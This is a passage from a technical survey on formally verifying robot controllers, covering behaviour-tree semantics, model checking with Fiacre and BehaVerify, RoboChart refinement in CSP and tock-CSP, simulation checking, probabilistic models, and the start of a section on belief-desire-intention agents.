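The table doesn't specify whether a sequence should start again from its first child or resume at the child that returned running on the last tick. Take Sequence(*BatteryOK*, *Deliver*), where *BatteryOK* succeeds if the charge is at least 20%, and let the charge fall from 20% to 19% between two ticks.

| Tick | Charge | Reactive sequence | Sequence with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
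| 1 | 20% | *BatteryOK* succeeds, *Deliver* starts; returns running | *BatteryOK* succeeds, *Deliver* starts; returns running |
| 2 | 19% | *BatteryOK* fails, the node halts *Deliver*; returns failure | *Deliver* continues without a new battery check; returns running |

A reactive sequence starts from its first child on every tick. A sequence with memory stores the position of the running child and resumes there. They correspond to two readings of the dispatcher's "unless the battery is low". The reactive sequence checks the battery throughout the trip, while the sequence with memory checks it only at departure.

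Both nodes go by the name "Sequence". In Michele Colledanchise and Petter Ögren's textbook *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2018), the word means the reactive kind. In BehaviorTree.CPP, a widely used C++ library, it means the kind with memory. Ghiorzi and colleagues set out the correspondence in a table, of which these are the rows for sequences:

| After a child returns running | Colledanchise and Ögren | BehaviorTree.CPP | Ghiorzi and colleagues |
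|---|---|---|---|
| Starts again from the first child | Sequence | ReactiveSequence | ReactiveSequence |
| Resumes at the running child | Sequence with memory | Sequence | SequenceWithMemory |
| Resumes at the running child, and keeps its place after a failure too | – | SequenceWithMemory | – |

If an engineer copies a tree from the textbook into BehaviorTree.CPP and keeps the node names, the robot no longer checks its battery on the way. Ghiorzi and colleagues also use the name "SequenceWithMemory" for a different node than the library does. The names of fallback nodes vary in the same way.

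Some trees need both reactive nodes and nodes with memory. Suppose the engineer adds a charging option, making the tree Fallback(Sequence(*BatteryOK*, *Deliver*), *Charge*), with a reactive sequence. At 19% charge, the sequence fails and the robot drives to its charger. If the fallback is also reactive, it ticks the sequence first on every tick. As soon as the charge reaches 20%, *BatteryOK* succeeds, *Deliver* starts and the fallback halts *Charge*. The robot leaves, its charge drops to 19% and it turns back. A fallback with memory instead resumes *Charge* on each tick until the battery is full.

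### Why halting needs a definition

On the second tick of the example, the reactive sequence returns failure without ticking *Deliver*. But the code that *Deliver* started on the first tick is still driving the robot in its own thread, and skipping the tick does not stop it. The semantics therefore needs a separate halt signal, with rules for when a node sends it, whether the tree waits for the action to stop, and what a halted action returns.

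Under Ghiorzi and colleagues' rules, a reactive sequence or fallback that stops at one child halts every later child that is still running. The tree waits until the halted action has stopped, which they assume takes less than one tick period. The delivery robot, travelling at 2 m/s, needs a second to brake to a standstill, or ten ticks of 0.1 s. For this robot, "stopped" can therefore mean at most that the driving software has given up the delivery and begun to brake. A proof that treats the halted robot as stationary would be wrong about its position by up to a metre.

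A parallel node that needs only one success can return while another child is still running. Ingrand's translation into Fiacre has a setting that makes the node halt any children still running and another that makes it wait for them to finish. A halted action returns failure. In *Documentation for BT2Fiacre*, Ingrand considers it an advantage of translation that such choices must be made explicit, whereas libraries often left them to the implementer.

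A reactive node ticks a child and halts the later siblings only after that child has returned a status. In the all-reactive charging tree, *Deliver* therefore starts while *Charge* is still active, and for a short time both may send commands to the wheels. The programmer of each action could guard against this. Ghiorzi and colleagues would prefer rules that prevent it for every tree, but they leave the problem unsolved.

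### From a tree to a transition system

*Formalizing Stateful Behavior Trees* (Serbinowska, Karsai and colleagues, 2024) defines these trees independently of any programming language. A state consists of the active node, the status of every node, and the contents of the blackboard, the memory that the nodes share. A fourth status, *invalid*, marks a node that has not returned on the current tick. A transition function maps each state and input from the environment to the set of possible next states. The active node can change only to its parent or one of its children, and only the active node's status can change, except that a new tick resets every status to invalid.

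If the blackboard and the inputs have finitely many possible values, the tree is equivalent to a finite state machine, and a model checker can in principle search it completely. A tree with *n* nodes has at most *n* × 4ⁿ combinations of active node and statuses for each set of values on the blackboard. This limit is 192 for the three-node tree Sequence(*BatteryOK*, *Deliver*) and about 3 × 10²⁴ for a tree of 38 nodes, although a run can reach only a tiny fraction of these combinations. Serbinowska and colleagues show that trees whose blackboard can hold integers of any size have the computing power of Turing machines, so no algorithm can decide every question about their behaviour.

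### One model, checked and then executed

Ingrand's tool, BT2FIACRE, turns every node into a small state machine and runs these machines in parallel. They share an array with one record per node. To tick a child, the parent writes its own name into the child's record. The child does its work, stores its return value and clears the name, and the parent, which has been waiting for that, reads the value. A sequence also has a counter for the child that it will tick next. After a child returns running, an ordinary sequence sets the counter to that child, while a reactive sequence sets it back to 1. The whole difference in the two-tick example comes down to that one assignment. (Ingrand's node names follow BehaviorTree.CPP, so his "Sequence" is the kind with memory.)

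The tool produces two versions of the model, one for checking and one for the robot, which differ only at the leaves. In the checking version, a condition may return success or failure on any tick, and an action may return any of the three values. In the robot version, each leaf calls a C or C++ function that reads a sensor or commands a motor, and an engine called HIPPO executes the model in place of an ordinary behaviour tree library. Ingrand argues that every trace of the robot version is also a trace of the checking version, so whatever he proves about all traces of the checking version also holds for the robot version.

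This removes the step from a verified model to a separately written program, a common weak point. The proof does not cover the functions at the leaves. If the function behind *BatteryOK* reads the wrong sensor, HIPPO will follow the tree's rules exactly and the robot will drain its battery. The translator may also contain errors, as Ingrand acknowledges.

His main test was a drone that surveys an area with a camera, controlled by a tree of 38 nodes. On every tick, a reactive sequence goes first to a battery branch, then to a branch that checks localisation, and then to the mission itself. The battery branch measures the charge, lands the drone if the charge is critical, and sends it to its charging station if the charge is low. The analysis tools found 49,196,302 state classes, each combining the values of all variables with timing information. The search took 4,553 s (about 76 minutes) on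 a server with 256 GB of memory.

Ingrand then proved that a critical battery reading always leads to a landing attempt within two ticks. His tool can assign time to the root only, the leaves only, or every node. He used the third option, in which each node that runs takes one time unit, so "two ticks" here means two nodes rather than two passes through the tree. This fits the battery branch, where two nodes stand between the measurement and the landing action. The proof covers the start of the landing action but not the descent that follows.

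Ingrand injected random faults into the battery level and the localisation while HIPPO flew the mission, and the drone landed as intended. He calls HIPPO's overhead negligible.

He also modelled a Mars rover example that Oliver Biggar and Mohammad Zamani had introduced in 2020. The rover unfolds solar panels to charge its battery and should fold them in a storm. The model has 20,783 state classes, and the tools built it in about half a second. The property that the panels are never open during a storm was false, as in earlier studies. This requirement is very strict, since a storm that begins while the panels are open violates it before the tree can react. A later recreation of the example, with a slightly different property, revealed a fault in the tree itself. Low power takes priority over hibernation, so a rover with a weak battery does not hibernate in a storm.

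The largest model came from Nav2, a popular navigation package for the Robot Operating System (ROS 2). Its tree computes a path and follows it. If that fails, it tries four remedies in turn: clearing the obstacle maps, rotating on the spot, waiting five seconds and backing up by 15 cm. The model has 171,656,098 states, and building it took 5,777 s. Ingrand checked whether each node could finish, succeed, fail or be halted, and found nothing unexpected.

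Nav2 also defines its own node types. One of these, *Recovery*, has two children and runs the second only if the first fails. If the second succeeds, the node tries the first again, up to a set number of times. Ingrand built a small tree with one permitted retry. The model checker confirmed that the node fails if the second child fails or if the first child fails again on the retry, but not when the first child fails on the first attempt. Such checks test whether a translation gives a node its intended meaning before anyone uses the node in a large tree.

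### The drone proofs without time limits

Ingrand also reports proofs of four properties without a deadline. The properties are that the drone eventually tries to land after a critical battery reading or a localisation failure, that it eventually heads for the charging station after a low reading, and that the mission eventually fails if the camera action fails. As printed, each formula has the form "always *p* implies eventually *q*", with no brackets around the implication. If "always" applies only to *p*, the formula means (G *p*) → F *q* instead of the intended G(*p* → F *q*), which is the same bracketing error as in the recharging rule. The formula would then hold vacuously, because every run starts with a good battery and no failures, so *p* is false at the start.

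The tools come from LAAS-CNRS, the French laboratory where Ingrand works. Its manual for the model checker, *selt*, gives an example of exactly this form, in which "always" applies first. But a compiler called frac translates Ingrand's formulas before they reach the model checker, and LAAS-CNRS's documentation for frac is less clear. *frac properties* lists the operators without their order of precedence, and *The Fiacre Language* records that a 2014 release corrected the precedence in such formulas but does not give the rule.

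The running times are better evidence. Ingrand reports 0.001 s for each of these proofs. A model checker has to examine all 49 million reachable states to prove G(*p* → F *q*), and it cannot do that in a millisecond. Ingrand's proof that the drone never flies above 6 m does require the full search, and it took 242 s. The model checker can prove (G *p*) → F *q* without searching past the initial state, because *p* is false there.

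The intended formula for the camera requirement is false in the model used for checking, because an action in that model may return running on every tick forever. In some runs, the camera action fails and the drone never reaches its next waypoint, so the mission never fails.

The four proofs were therefore almost certainly vacuous. This does not affect the timed result, because Ingrand wrote it with a ready-made "leads to … within" pattern in which a bracket cannot be misplaced, and its proof took 49 s. The timed result also covers the first of the four requirements, so the other three remain unproved.

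### One transition per tick

A model that takes a separate step for each node visit becomes unwieldy as trees grow. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that represents an entire tick as a single transition. On the first tick of Sequence(*BatteryOK*, *Deliver*), the active position moves from the sequence to *BatteryOK*, back to the sequence, on to *Deliver* and back again, and then the surroundings change. A node-by-node model needs a step for each of these, whereas BehaVerify computes the final result and moves there in one step. The tool keeps the intermediate values of any variable that changes during a tick, so a specification can still refer to them.

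Treating a tick as a single transition loses nothing that matters to the specifications. Within a tick, each node runs at most once, in an order fixed by the tree, so the outcome depends only on the starting values and any nondeterministic choices made along the way. BehaVerify represents those choices as alternatives within the transition. It does not need to store nodes' activity or return values separately, because both follow from the variables. The number of states therefore depends on the variables rather than the number of nodes.

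To measure the effect, Serbinowska and colleagues ran both encodings in the same tool on an artificial tree of increasing size, with a limit of five minutes per run. They checked one property in LTL and one in computation tree logic (CTL), which can also express that at least one continuation reaches a goal.

| Nodes | CTL, one step per tick | CTL, one step per node | LTL, one step per tick | LTL, one step per node |
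|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 0.02 s | 0.62 s | 0.38 s | 3.54 s |
| 135 | 0.06 s | 4.62 s | 1.31 s | 35.49 s |
| 263 | 0.11 s | 53.03 s | 4.27 s | over 5 min |
| 2,055 | 2.24 s | over 5 min | 153.65 s | over 5 min |

Wherever verification finished with both encodings, the verdicts were the same. For the tree with 263 nodes, the compact model had about 770 reachable states and the other had about 74,000. In an earlier comparison, BehaVerify handled trees with 20,000 nodes and a rival tool, MoVe4BT, handled trees with 200, but that comparison could not separate the effect of the encoding from other differences between the tools. The new experiment can, although its tree uses only a counter and a Boolean variable. A real robot's tree may have far fewer nodes and far more data, and the data determine the number of states.

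BehaVerify can also generate a Python program from the tree, and its developers have run such programs on underwater vehicles and quadcopters. Unlike HIPPO, which executes the checked model, this approach executes a separate program, so the verification result depends on the code generator being correct. The developers test for discrepancies by generating a second version in Haskell and comparing the two programs with each other and with the model.

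### The battery fault in the drone's tree

Serbinowska and colleagues then recreated Ingrand's drone. The copy is not exact, because BehaVerify follows the rules of PyTrees, a Python library whose plain sequence is reactive. They checked the height limit on two versions, the closest copy they could make and a rewrite that moves the memory from the nodes to the blackboard. BehaVerify took 87 s on the copy and 0.5 s on the rewrite. Ingrand's tools exceeded the five-minute time limit on both.

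They describe BehaVerify as several orders of magnitude faster, but their figures support a smaller speedup for the copy. If the other tools need more than 300 s, BehaVerify is at least 3.5 times faster on the copy and at least 600 times faster on the rewrite. In Ingrand's own study, his tools completed the task in about 80 minutes on a machine with 16 times as much memory.

More importantly, Serbinowska and colleagues found a fault that nobody had reported. They checked that the landing action is active whenever the main part of the tree is active and the battery is critical. In the copy of Ingrand's tree, this is not always true. The cause is the sequence with memory in the battery branch. When the charge is low, the branch sends the drone to its charging station, and that action returns running. On the next tick, the sequence resumes at the flight and skips the battery measurement, so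 the drone keeps flying even if the charge becomes critical on the way. This is the same fault as in the two-tick example, but in a tree that had already passed a formal check.

The fault is consistent with Ingrand's timed proof. He proved that a landing attempt follows every critical *reading*, but the drone takes no readings on its way to the charging station. Serbinowska and colleagues explain that his tools missed the fault because his specification did not require the battery to be checked. They add that Fiacre can express the fault and should in principle reveal it, given enough time and memory. Revealing it would also require a model in which the battery can run down between measurements. Ingrand lists support for variables that change from outside the tree as a future addition to his notation.

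If the battery branch used a reactive sequence, the drone would measure its charge on every tick. The designer would then have to define what happens to the flight when the landing action takes over, which again raises the question of how to halt a running action.

### What these models assume about a tick

BehaVerify assumes that every node returns instantly and that the surroundings change only between ticks. Ghiorzi and colleagues make the milder assumption that conditions take negligible time compared with a tick and have no side effects. On a robot, a tick takes time, and messages between programs add further delays. If a tick lasts 50 ms, the delivery robot travels 10 cm during it. Even if a check at the start of the tick finds nobody within 0.5 m, someone may be that close by the time the last action in the tree begins. A model with instant ticks has no run in which this happens.

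The assumption also hides faults unrelated to speed. Suppose an engineer writes the charging tree as Fallback(Sequence(*BatteryOK*, *Deliver*), Sequence(*BatteryLow*, *Charge*)), where *BatteryLow* is true exactly when *BatteryOK* is false. If the surroundings stay fixed during a tick, one of the two checks must succeed, so the robot always has something to do. On the robot, however, each check may read the sensor separately. If the charge is near the 20% threshold, *BatteryOK* may fail on a reading of 19.9%, and *BatteryLow* may then fail on a reading of 20.0%. The tree then returns failure, and the robot stands still.

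Ingrand's conditions would expose this fault, because his model for checking lets each condition return either value every time the tree ticks it. However, the model checker then also reports runs that could never happen, such as one in which a battery alternates between full and empty. His other kind of check compares a stored variable with a threshold. The drone's battery branch uses this kind. One node measures the charge and stores the result, and the later checks on that tick all use the stored value. If the delivery robot did the same, its two checks could not disagree, and on this point the assumption of fixed surroundings would hold for both the robot and the model.

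## State machines and refinement in RoboChart

State machine diagrams are an older alternative to behaviour trees, with boxes for the robot's states and arrows for the events that move it between them. Most published diagrams leave part of the robot's behaviour unspecified. *Modelling and Verification of Timed Robotic Controllers* (Ribeiro, Miyazawa and colleagues, 2017) examines one for a swarm of robots that push a tall object towards a goal. A robot that loses sight of the object for longer than a set time goes back to searching for it, but the diagram doesn't specify whether the robot breaks off its current manoeuvre immediately or finishes it first. Even with the implementation details in the original article, Ribeiro and colleagues could not tell whether another team could build the controller correctly.

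Miyazawa, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) found similar gaps in a diagram for foraging robots, which carry objects part of the way to a nest and then hand them over to another robot. The diagram has no initial state, and it doesn't show when a robot gives up waiting for a handover. They redrew the controller in RoboChart, a graphical language from the University of York that looks like such diagrams but has a formal semantics. When they analysed the new version, they found another ambiguity. A robot that has stored its object in the nest and also exceeded its carrying distance may either go back for another object or wait to hand over the one it no longer has.

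### Modules, platforms and controllers

A complete RoboChart model is a module, which contains one robotic platform and one or more controllers. The platform lists the variables, operations and events that the hardware provides to the software. For the delivery robot, these could include a variable for the charge, the operations *drive* and *brake*, and the events *person* and *clear*. The event *person* stands for all the processing between the camera and the conclusion that somebody is in the way. Each controller contains one or more state machines, which run in parallel.

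RoboChart also has rules about which diagrams are valid. At a junction, a machine must choose its next transition without waiting, so the conditions on the outgoing transitions must cover every case. If one transition requires a charge above 20% and the other a charge below 20%, the diagram breaks this rule because neither transition is available at exactly 20%. RoboTool, the editor for RoboChart, can't detect this error from the diagram's syntax alone, but a later check of the model would report it as a deadlock, a state from which nothing further can happen.

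Time appears in the diagrams explicitly:

| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| #C | Reset clock C |
| since(C) | Time since the last reset of C |
| sinceEntry(S) | Time since the machine entered state S |
| wait(d) | Budget: let *d* time units pass |
| A <{d} | Deadline: action A must finish within *d* time units |

A probabilistic junction has a probability on each outgoing transition, such as 0.9 for a free corridor and 0.1 for a blocked one. Later extensions allow neural networks as components.

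As with behaviour tree libraries, RoboChart's semantics depend on the version. In the *RoboChart Reference Manual* by Miyazawa, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2016), operations take no time and communication with the platform is synchronous, so both sides must be ready. In the 2019 definition, an operation without a stated duration can take any amount of time, and communication with the platform is asynchronous, because software can ignore a sensor's input but can't block the sensor.

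### From a diagram to CSP

RoboTool translates each diagram into CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes), a process algebra. A process algebra is a notation for building large systems from small processes with a few operators. Processes perform events, which are instantaneous and may involve several processes at once.

| CSP | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *a* → *P* | Perform event *a*, then behave as *P* |
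| *P* □ *Q* | External choice: the surroundings select *P* or *Q* |
| *P* ⊓ *Q* | Internal choice: the surroundings have no influence on the selection |
| *P* ‖ *Q* | Run in parallel; neither can perform a shared event without the other |
| *P* \ *A* | Behave as *P*, with the events in *A* hidden from observers |
| Stop | Do nothing |

A controller for the delivery robot could have two states, *Moving* and *Stopped*. It gives the command *drive* on entering *Moving* and *brake* on entering *Stopped*. The event *person* takes it from *Moving* to *Stopped*, and the event *clear* takes it back.

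The translation begins with the choice of events, which here are the two inputs and the two commands. Each state then becomes a process that waits for its input, gives the next state's command and continues as that state:

- MOVING = *person* → *brake* → STOPPED
- STOPPED = *clear* → *drive* → MOVING

The arrow from the initial junction supplies the starting point:

- ROBOT = *drive* → MOVING

The robot doesn't run alone, so the last step puts it in parallel with a detector:

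- DETECTOR = *person* → *clear* → DETECTOR

The two processes share the events *person* and *clear*, and together they repeat the cycle *drive*, *person*, *brake*, *clear* forever. If a second person can step out before the first has left, and the detector reports both, its sequence becomes *person* → *person* → *clear*. After the robot has braked, it accepts only *clear*, while the detector offers only the second *person*. Neither event can happen, so the system deadlocks. A real detector would not wait until the robot could accept the event, which is why the 2019 rules require asynchronous connections to the platform.

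RoboTool's own translation is longer. Every state is a separate process that waits for an *enter* event, performs its entry action and confirms with *entered*. Further events mark the exit from a state, and another process stores the variables. The translation hides this internal communication. For the two-state controller, the visible sequence of inputs and commands is the same as in the short version.

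### Three kinds of refinement

In CSP, a specification is a process, and an implementation is correct if it refines that process. The FDR tool checks this automatically by exploring both. What it compares depends on the chosen model of behaviour. The three main models are traces, stable failures, and failures and divergences (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026, *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*).

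A trace in CSP is a finite sequence of visible events, such as ⟨*drive*, *person*, *brake*⟩. Implementation *I* refines specification *S* in the traces model if

traces(*I*) ⊆ traces(*S*).

If ROBOT is the specification, a controller that drives on after *person* without braking fails the check, because ⟨*drive*, *person*, *clear*⟩ is not a trace of ROBOT. But Stop passes, because its only trace is the empty one, ⟨⟩, which every process has. A robot that does nothing therefore refines every specification in the traces model.

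The stable-failures model also records what a process can refuse. A failure is a pair (*s*, *X*), which means that after the trace *s* the process can reach a state where it has no internal step left to take and refuses every event in *X*. Refinement now requires

traces(*I*) ⊆ traces(*S*) and failures(*I*) ⊆ failures(*S*).

Stop has the failure (⟨⟩, {*drive*}) because it refuses *drive* at the start. *drive* is the one event ROBOT must accept at that point, so ROBOT does not have this failure and the idle robot no longer refines it.

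This model still has a gap. Suppose the robot's software replans its route for ever and never sends a command. An outside observer sees only the empty trace. Because the software always has another internal step to take, it never reaches a state in which a refusal counts, so it has no failures at all and passes the check. The failures-divergences model closes this gap by recording divergences, the traces after which a process can take internal steps for ever. It treats a process that has diverged as capable of anything, adds the corresponding failures, and requires that

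divergences(*I*) ⊆ divergences(*S*) and failures⊥(*I*) ⊆ failures⊥(*S*),

where failures⊥ is the enlarged set.

| Candidate, checked against ROBOT | Traces | Stable failures | Failures and divergences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives on without braking | fails | fails | fails |
| Does nothing | passes | fails | fails |
| Replans for ever | passes | passes | fails |
| Brakes and drives on as specified | passes | passes | passes |

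Refinement is compositional, so if an engineer replaces one state machine in a controller with a refinement of it, the new controller refines the old one. Refinement also makes the ambiguity in the foraging robot useful. The design can leave the choice open, and any property established for it by refinement checks will still hold whichever way a later version resolves the choice.

Refinement can't express everything that temporal logic can. Miyazawa and colleagues cite a result by Gavin Lowe that refinement checks cover the bounded, positive fragment of LTL. The recharging rule G(*low* → F *charging*) falls outside this fragment because F ("eventually") has no bound. The rule would need a deadline before it could be checked by refinement.

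### One deadline met, one missed

The timed semantics of RoboChart uses tock-CSP, in which an extra event, *tock*, marks the passage of one time unit. All processes share this event, so time passes for all of them together. Internal steps take priority over *tock*, so time can't pass while any process can still take an internal step.

Let one unit be 0.1 s, and suppose the delivery robot must be stationary within 1.2 s of detecting a person. In the worst case it waits one unit for its next decision, brakes, and needs another ten units to stop from 2 m/s:

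(wait(1); *brake*; wait(10)) <{12}

In the semantics, this action runs in parallel with a counter that permits at most 12 *tock* events. If the platform accepts the brake command immediately, the action finishes after 11 of them, the counter ends with it, and the robot meets its deadline.

On a wet floor, the brakes might achieve a deceleration of only 1.6 m/s². Stopping then takes 1.25 s, or 13 units when rounded up, and the whole action takes 14. The counter allows only twelve *tocks*, so the action can't finish. The model reaches a timelock, a state in which no event can occur and time can't advance. This shows that a deadline is incompatible with the rest of the design. FDR finds timelocks by checking that the model never refuses *tock*. Tock-CSP has no equations of motion, so the braking times are inputs, and the check would not detect an error in the assumed braking force.

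### Checking a simulation against the design

Engineers usually test a design in a simulator before building it, and they normally write the simulation by hand. If the simulated robot hits someone, they must find out whether the design or the simulation is at fault. *Verified Simulation for Robotics* (Cavalcanti, Sampaio and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem with RoboSim, a diagram notation for simulations. RoboSim has a semantics in the same framework as RoboChart's.

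A RoboChart design reacts to events whenever they occur, whereas a simulation runs in cycles. In each cycle it reads the sensor registers, computes, writes to the actuator registers and waits for the next cycle. In RoboSim, *person* becomes a Boolean variable that the machine reads once per cycle, and an event called *exec* marks where the machine must wait for the next cycle.

Comparing the two models directly would be pointless because the simulation reads registers and the RoboChart design reacts to events. Cavalcanti and colleagues therefore build the specification from the design, a mapping between its events and the simulation's registers, and a description of the cycle. Before checking refinement, they check whether the design fits into cycles. For example, if the delivery robot must wait exactly 0.3 s before driving off again and the simulation runs every 0.2 s, no cycle starts when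 the wait ends.

Writing the specification this way exposes assumptions that programmers of simulations usually leave unstated:

- Events never occur between sampling times. As with the distance readings in STL, the simulation has no record of what happens in between.
- Somebody has decided when to clear a register. If the robot detects an obstacle while it is turning, the simulation may keep the detection for later or discard it. The right choice depends on how long the turn takes compared with the cycle.
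- One event has priority when two arrive in the same cycle. The design may allow either order, but a simulation is normally deterministic and has to fix one.
- Reading, computing and writing take no time.

The *RoboSim Reference Manual* by Cavalcanti, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) includes five faulty simulations of a small robot that turns away from obstacles. One lacks the command that starts the robot moving, one lacks a condition on a transition, one has two conditions swapped, one may ignore an obstacle, and one puts an action in the wrong cycle. A simulation that passes the refinement check preserves the properties of the design, so a collision in it suggests a fault in the design. This conclusion depends on the listed assumptions and doesn't extend to the simulator's physics or to code that someone writes from the diagram.

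### Probabilities, and whether the semantics agree

CSP can represent the possibility that a corridor is blocked, but not the probability. RoboTool therefore also translates diagrams with probabilistic junctions into the input language of PRISM, which builds either a discrete-time Markov chain or a Markov decision process. In a discrete-time Markov chain, every state has a single probability distribution over next states. In a Markov decision process, a state may have several distributions, one for each available action, and the model doesn't specify how the action is chosen.

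Ye and Woodcock (2024) define these Markov models directly from the diagram in *RoboCertProb*. Each state records the value of every variable, the machine's position in the diagram and some bookkeeping. Their example is a robot that flips a coin and steps left or right along a line. The prose defines the constant PI as the probability of heads, which means a step right, but the formal transition assigns PI to the step left. This makes no difference with a fair coin, but PRISM would follow the transition, so with a biased coin the robot would drift the wrong way.

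PRISM also treats its model as complete, with no inputs from outside, but a RoboChart controller spends much of its time waiting for such inputs. If nothing in the PRISM model of the delivery robot produces the event *person*, the robot never has to brake, and the computed probability of a late stop is zero only because the input is missing. RoboCertProb therefore lets engineers specify the inputs, which its translator adds as further PRISM models.

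One diagram now has at least four mathematical meanings:

| Semantics | Tool | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| CSP | FDR | Can the robot deadlock? |
| Tock-CSP | FDR | Can it miss a deadline? |
| Markov models | PRISM | How likely is it to reach the charger? |
| Z-Machines, a simplified semantics | Isabelle/HOL, a theorem prover | Is it free of deadlock for data of any size? |

An engineer who combines results from these tools assumes that those results apply to the same robot. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) rely on this assumption in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, where they study a robot that inspects a nuclear store. The robot slows down when radiation passes one threshold and halts at a higher one. They check its functional behaviour with RoboChart and FDR, and its mission risks with PRISM. If the robot halted under different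 conditions in the two models, the results could not be combined into a single argument.

The untimed and timed semantics agree only if deleting every *tock* from a timed trace always leaves an untimed trace. A trace property proved in the untimed semantics would then also hold in the timed one. The converse need not be true, because deadlines and clocks rule out some runs. Miyazawa and colleagues left proving the relationship between the two semantics as a long-term aim. Yan and colleagues explain that RoboTool checks an unlabelled assertion under both, and the user decides which result matters.

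For the CSP semantics and the Markov models to be consistent, every sequence of events with a positive probability should be a CSP trace for the same inputs, and every CSP trace should have a positive probability under some resolution of the open choices. Each transition in Ye and Woodcock's Markov models takes one time unit, whereas an assignment in tock-CSP takes none, so "within 12 time units" can mean different things in the two. Ye and Woodcock consider their Markov semantics consistent with the PRISM translation because they derived it from that translation, but this doesn't show that either is consistent with CSP.

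RoboChart's designers intended the common foundation to be Hoare and He's Unifying Theories of Programming, a framework that expresses different semantics as relations in one logic. However, *Probabilistic unifying relations for modelling epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty* (2023) reports that its probabilistic theory covers sequential programs but not yet RoboChart's reactive behaviour (its exchange of events with the surroundings).

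### The autonomous chemical detector

Miyazawa and colleagues describe timed verification in most detail for a robot that searches for dangerous gas. The robot wanders at random, turns in response to its gas analysis, and drops a flag at the source. If it spends too long avoiding an obstacle and covers too little distance, it counts as stuck and wanders at random for a set time to get free.

They stated four properties of the timed model: it has no timelock, the machine resets its clock before any transition relies on it, no process takes internal steps for ever, and the robot can reach the state in which it has found the gas. FDR found timelocks in the movement machine. One occurs at the very start, where the machine must call the operation *randomWalk* at once, and another immediately after the call, where the operation must return at once. The machine can meet these deadlines only if the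 platform always accepts the call and the operation takes no time. The fault was thus a missing assumption about the platform rather than an error in the search strategy. (A companion notation, RoboWorld, lets engineers record assumptions about a robot's surroundings.)

The checks were quick, and so were those on three other models:

| Model | States, untimed | States, timed | Time to build timed model | Longest timed check |
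|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous chemical detector | 47 | 83 | 1.87 s | 0.07 s |
| Remote-controlled chemical detector | 70 | 504 | 0.10 s | 0.26 s |
| Alpha algorithm (keeps a swarm together) | 15 | 4,427 | 4.36 s | 0.48 s |
| Transporter (the swarm that pushes an object) | – | 78 | 15.65 s | 0.09 s |

These state counts are small partly because FDR replaces parts of a model with smaller equivalents before checking it. Miyazawa and colleagues point out that the uncompressed models are often large. Building the model can also take far longer than checking it, as it did for the transporter. Adding time to the alpha algorithm multiplied its number of states by almost 300.

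### What the restrictions cost

The other reason for the low counts is that the models contain very little data. FDR needs finite sets of values, so RoboTool by default replaces types such as integers and real numbers with sets of two or three values, and undefined functions with constants. Larger sets would quickly multiply the number of states. Miyazawa and colleagues concede that the default values may oversimplify a model. For example, a delivery robot whose charge can only be 0, 1 or 2 can't be tested properly against a threshold of 20%. Engineers can choose better values in the single file where RoboTool keeps them, but the result still covers only those values.

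Theorem proving avoids this limit. The Z-Machines semantics permits real numbers and unbounded sets, and Yan and colleagues describe a method that derives a condition for deadlock freedom, which Isabelle's automated tools can typically prove. They combine this method with FDR and PRISM to produce evidence for assurance cases. One of their case studies is a mail delivery robot with a rechargeable battery.

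RoboChart also excludes some features of ordinary state machine diagrams. A machine can't be in two parallel states, an arrow can't cross the border of a state that contains other states, and conditions can compare a clock only with a constant. An engineer may therefore have to redraw an existing diagram. The ban on border-crossing arrows lets RoboTool translate each part separately. It also lets an engineer replace one machine with a refinement and keep the results for the whole model.

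RoboTool translates the diagrams into CSP and generates standard assertions about deadlock, termination, determinism, timelocks and unreachable states, so engineers can run these checks without writing any CSP. They can also add simple assertions in controlled English. Less is automated for properties specific to one robot. Yan and colleagues generate some of these assertions from templates, but an engineer who wants to write a complex refinement check directly still needs to know CSP and the names RoboTool gives to the processes it generates. In the 2019 version, engineers also had to read FDR's counterexamples by hand and trace them back to the diagram.

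## Verifying the decisions of agents with beliefs and goals

Behaviour trees and state machines determine what the delivery robot does next, but they don't record its reasons. If the robot turns round in a corridor, an engineer may want to know whether it believed the corridor was blocked or its battery was low. The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model makes such reasons part of the program's state. Beliefs are the program's information, possibly incomplete or wrong, about itself and its surroundings. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, call a program a rational agent if it has explicit reasons for its choices and can explain them when necessary.

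In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (2014), Webster, Cameron and colleagues used such an agent to fly a simulated aircraft. They stress that the vocabulary is metaphorical. Saying that the agent believes something means only that a database contains an entry for it, such as *blocked*(*north*).

### One reasoning cycle

Gwendolen is a BDI programming language designed for verification. It has an operational semantics, which defines the steps that an agent can take from each state. The state consists mainly of beliefs and intentions. Each intention belongs to an event and holds a stack of deeds still to be done. A deed can add or remove a belief, set a new goal, or send a command to another part of the robot. The programmer supplies plans of the form

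event : guard ← deeds

A plan applies if its event has occurred and its guard is true of the agent's current beliefs and goals. Suppose the delivery robot is driving down the north corridor and has two plans for handling a blockage. In Gwendolen's notation, B means "the agent believes", + adds a belief, − removes one, and +! adds a goal.

- +*blocked*(*north*) : B *route*(*north*), ¬B *low* ← *stop*, −*route*(*north*), +*route*(*south*), *drive*(*south*)
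- +*blocked*(*north*) : B *route*(*north*), B *low* ← *stop*, −*route*(*north*), +!*charge*

The battery is at 60% when the camera software reports a pallet across the corridor. The agent's next cycle has four stages:

1. Perception: the agent adds the belief *blocked*(*north*). This addition is an event, so it starts a new intention.
2. Messages: the agent processes messages from other programs. Here there are none.
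3. Selection: the agent selects the new intention and looks for a plan. Both plans respond to the event, but only the first has a true guard, because *low* is not among the beliefs. The agent puts that plan's four deeds on the stack.
4. Execution: the agent takes the top deed, *stop*, and sends the command to the control layer, which brakes.

The other three deeds follow in later cycles. Between the second and third deeds, the agent has no belief about its route, so a plan whose guard requires one could not respond to an event that occurred then. Gwendolen's *lock* and *unlock* deeds can prevent this by making everything between them execute as a single step.

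The guard ¬B *low* requires only that the belief *low* be absent. If the battery sensor fails and reports nothing, the robot selects the first plan and takes the detour. A cautious programmer would instead require a positive belief that the charge is sufficient.

### Checking the program itself

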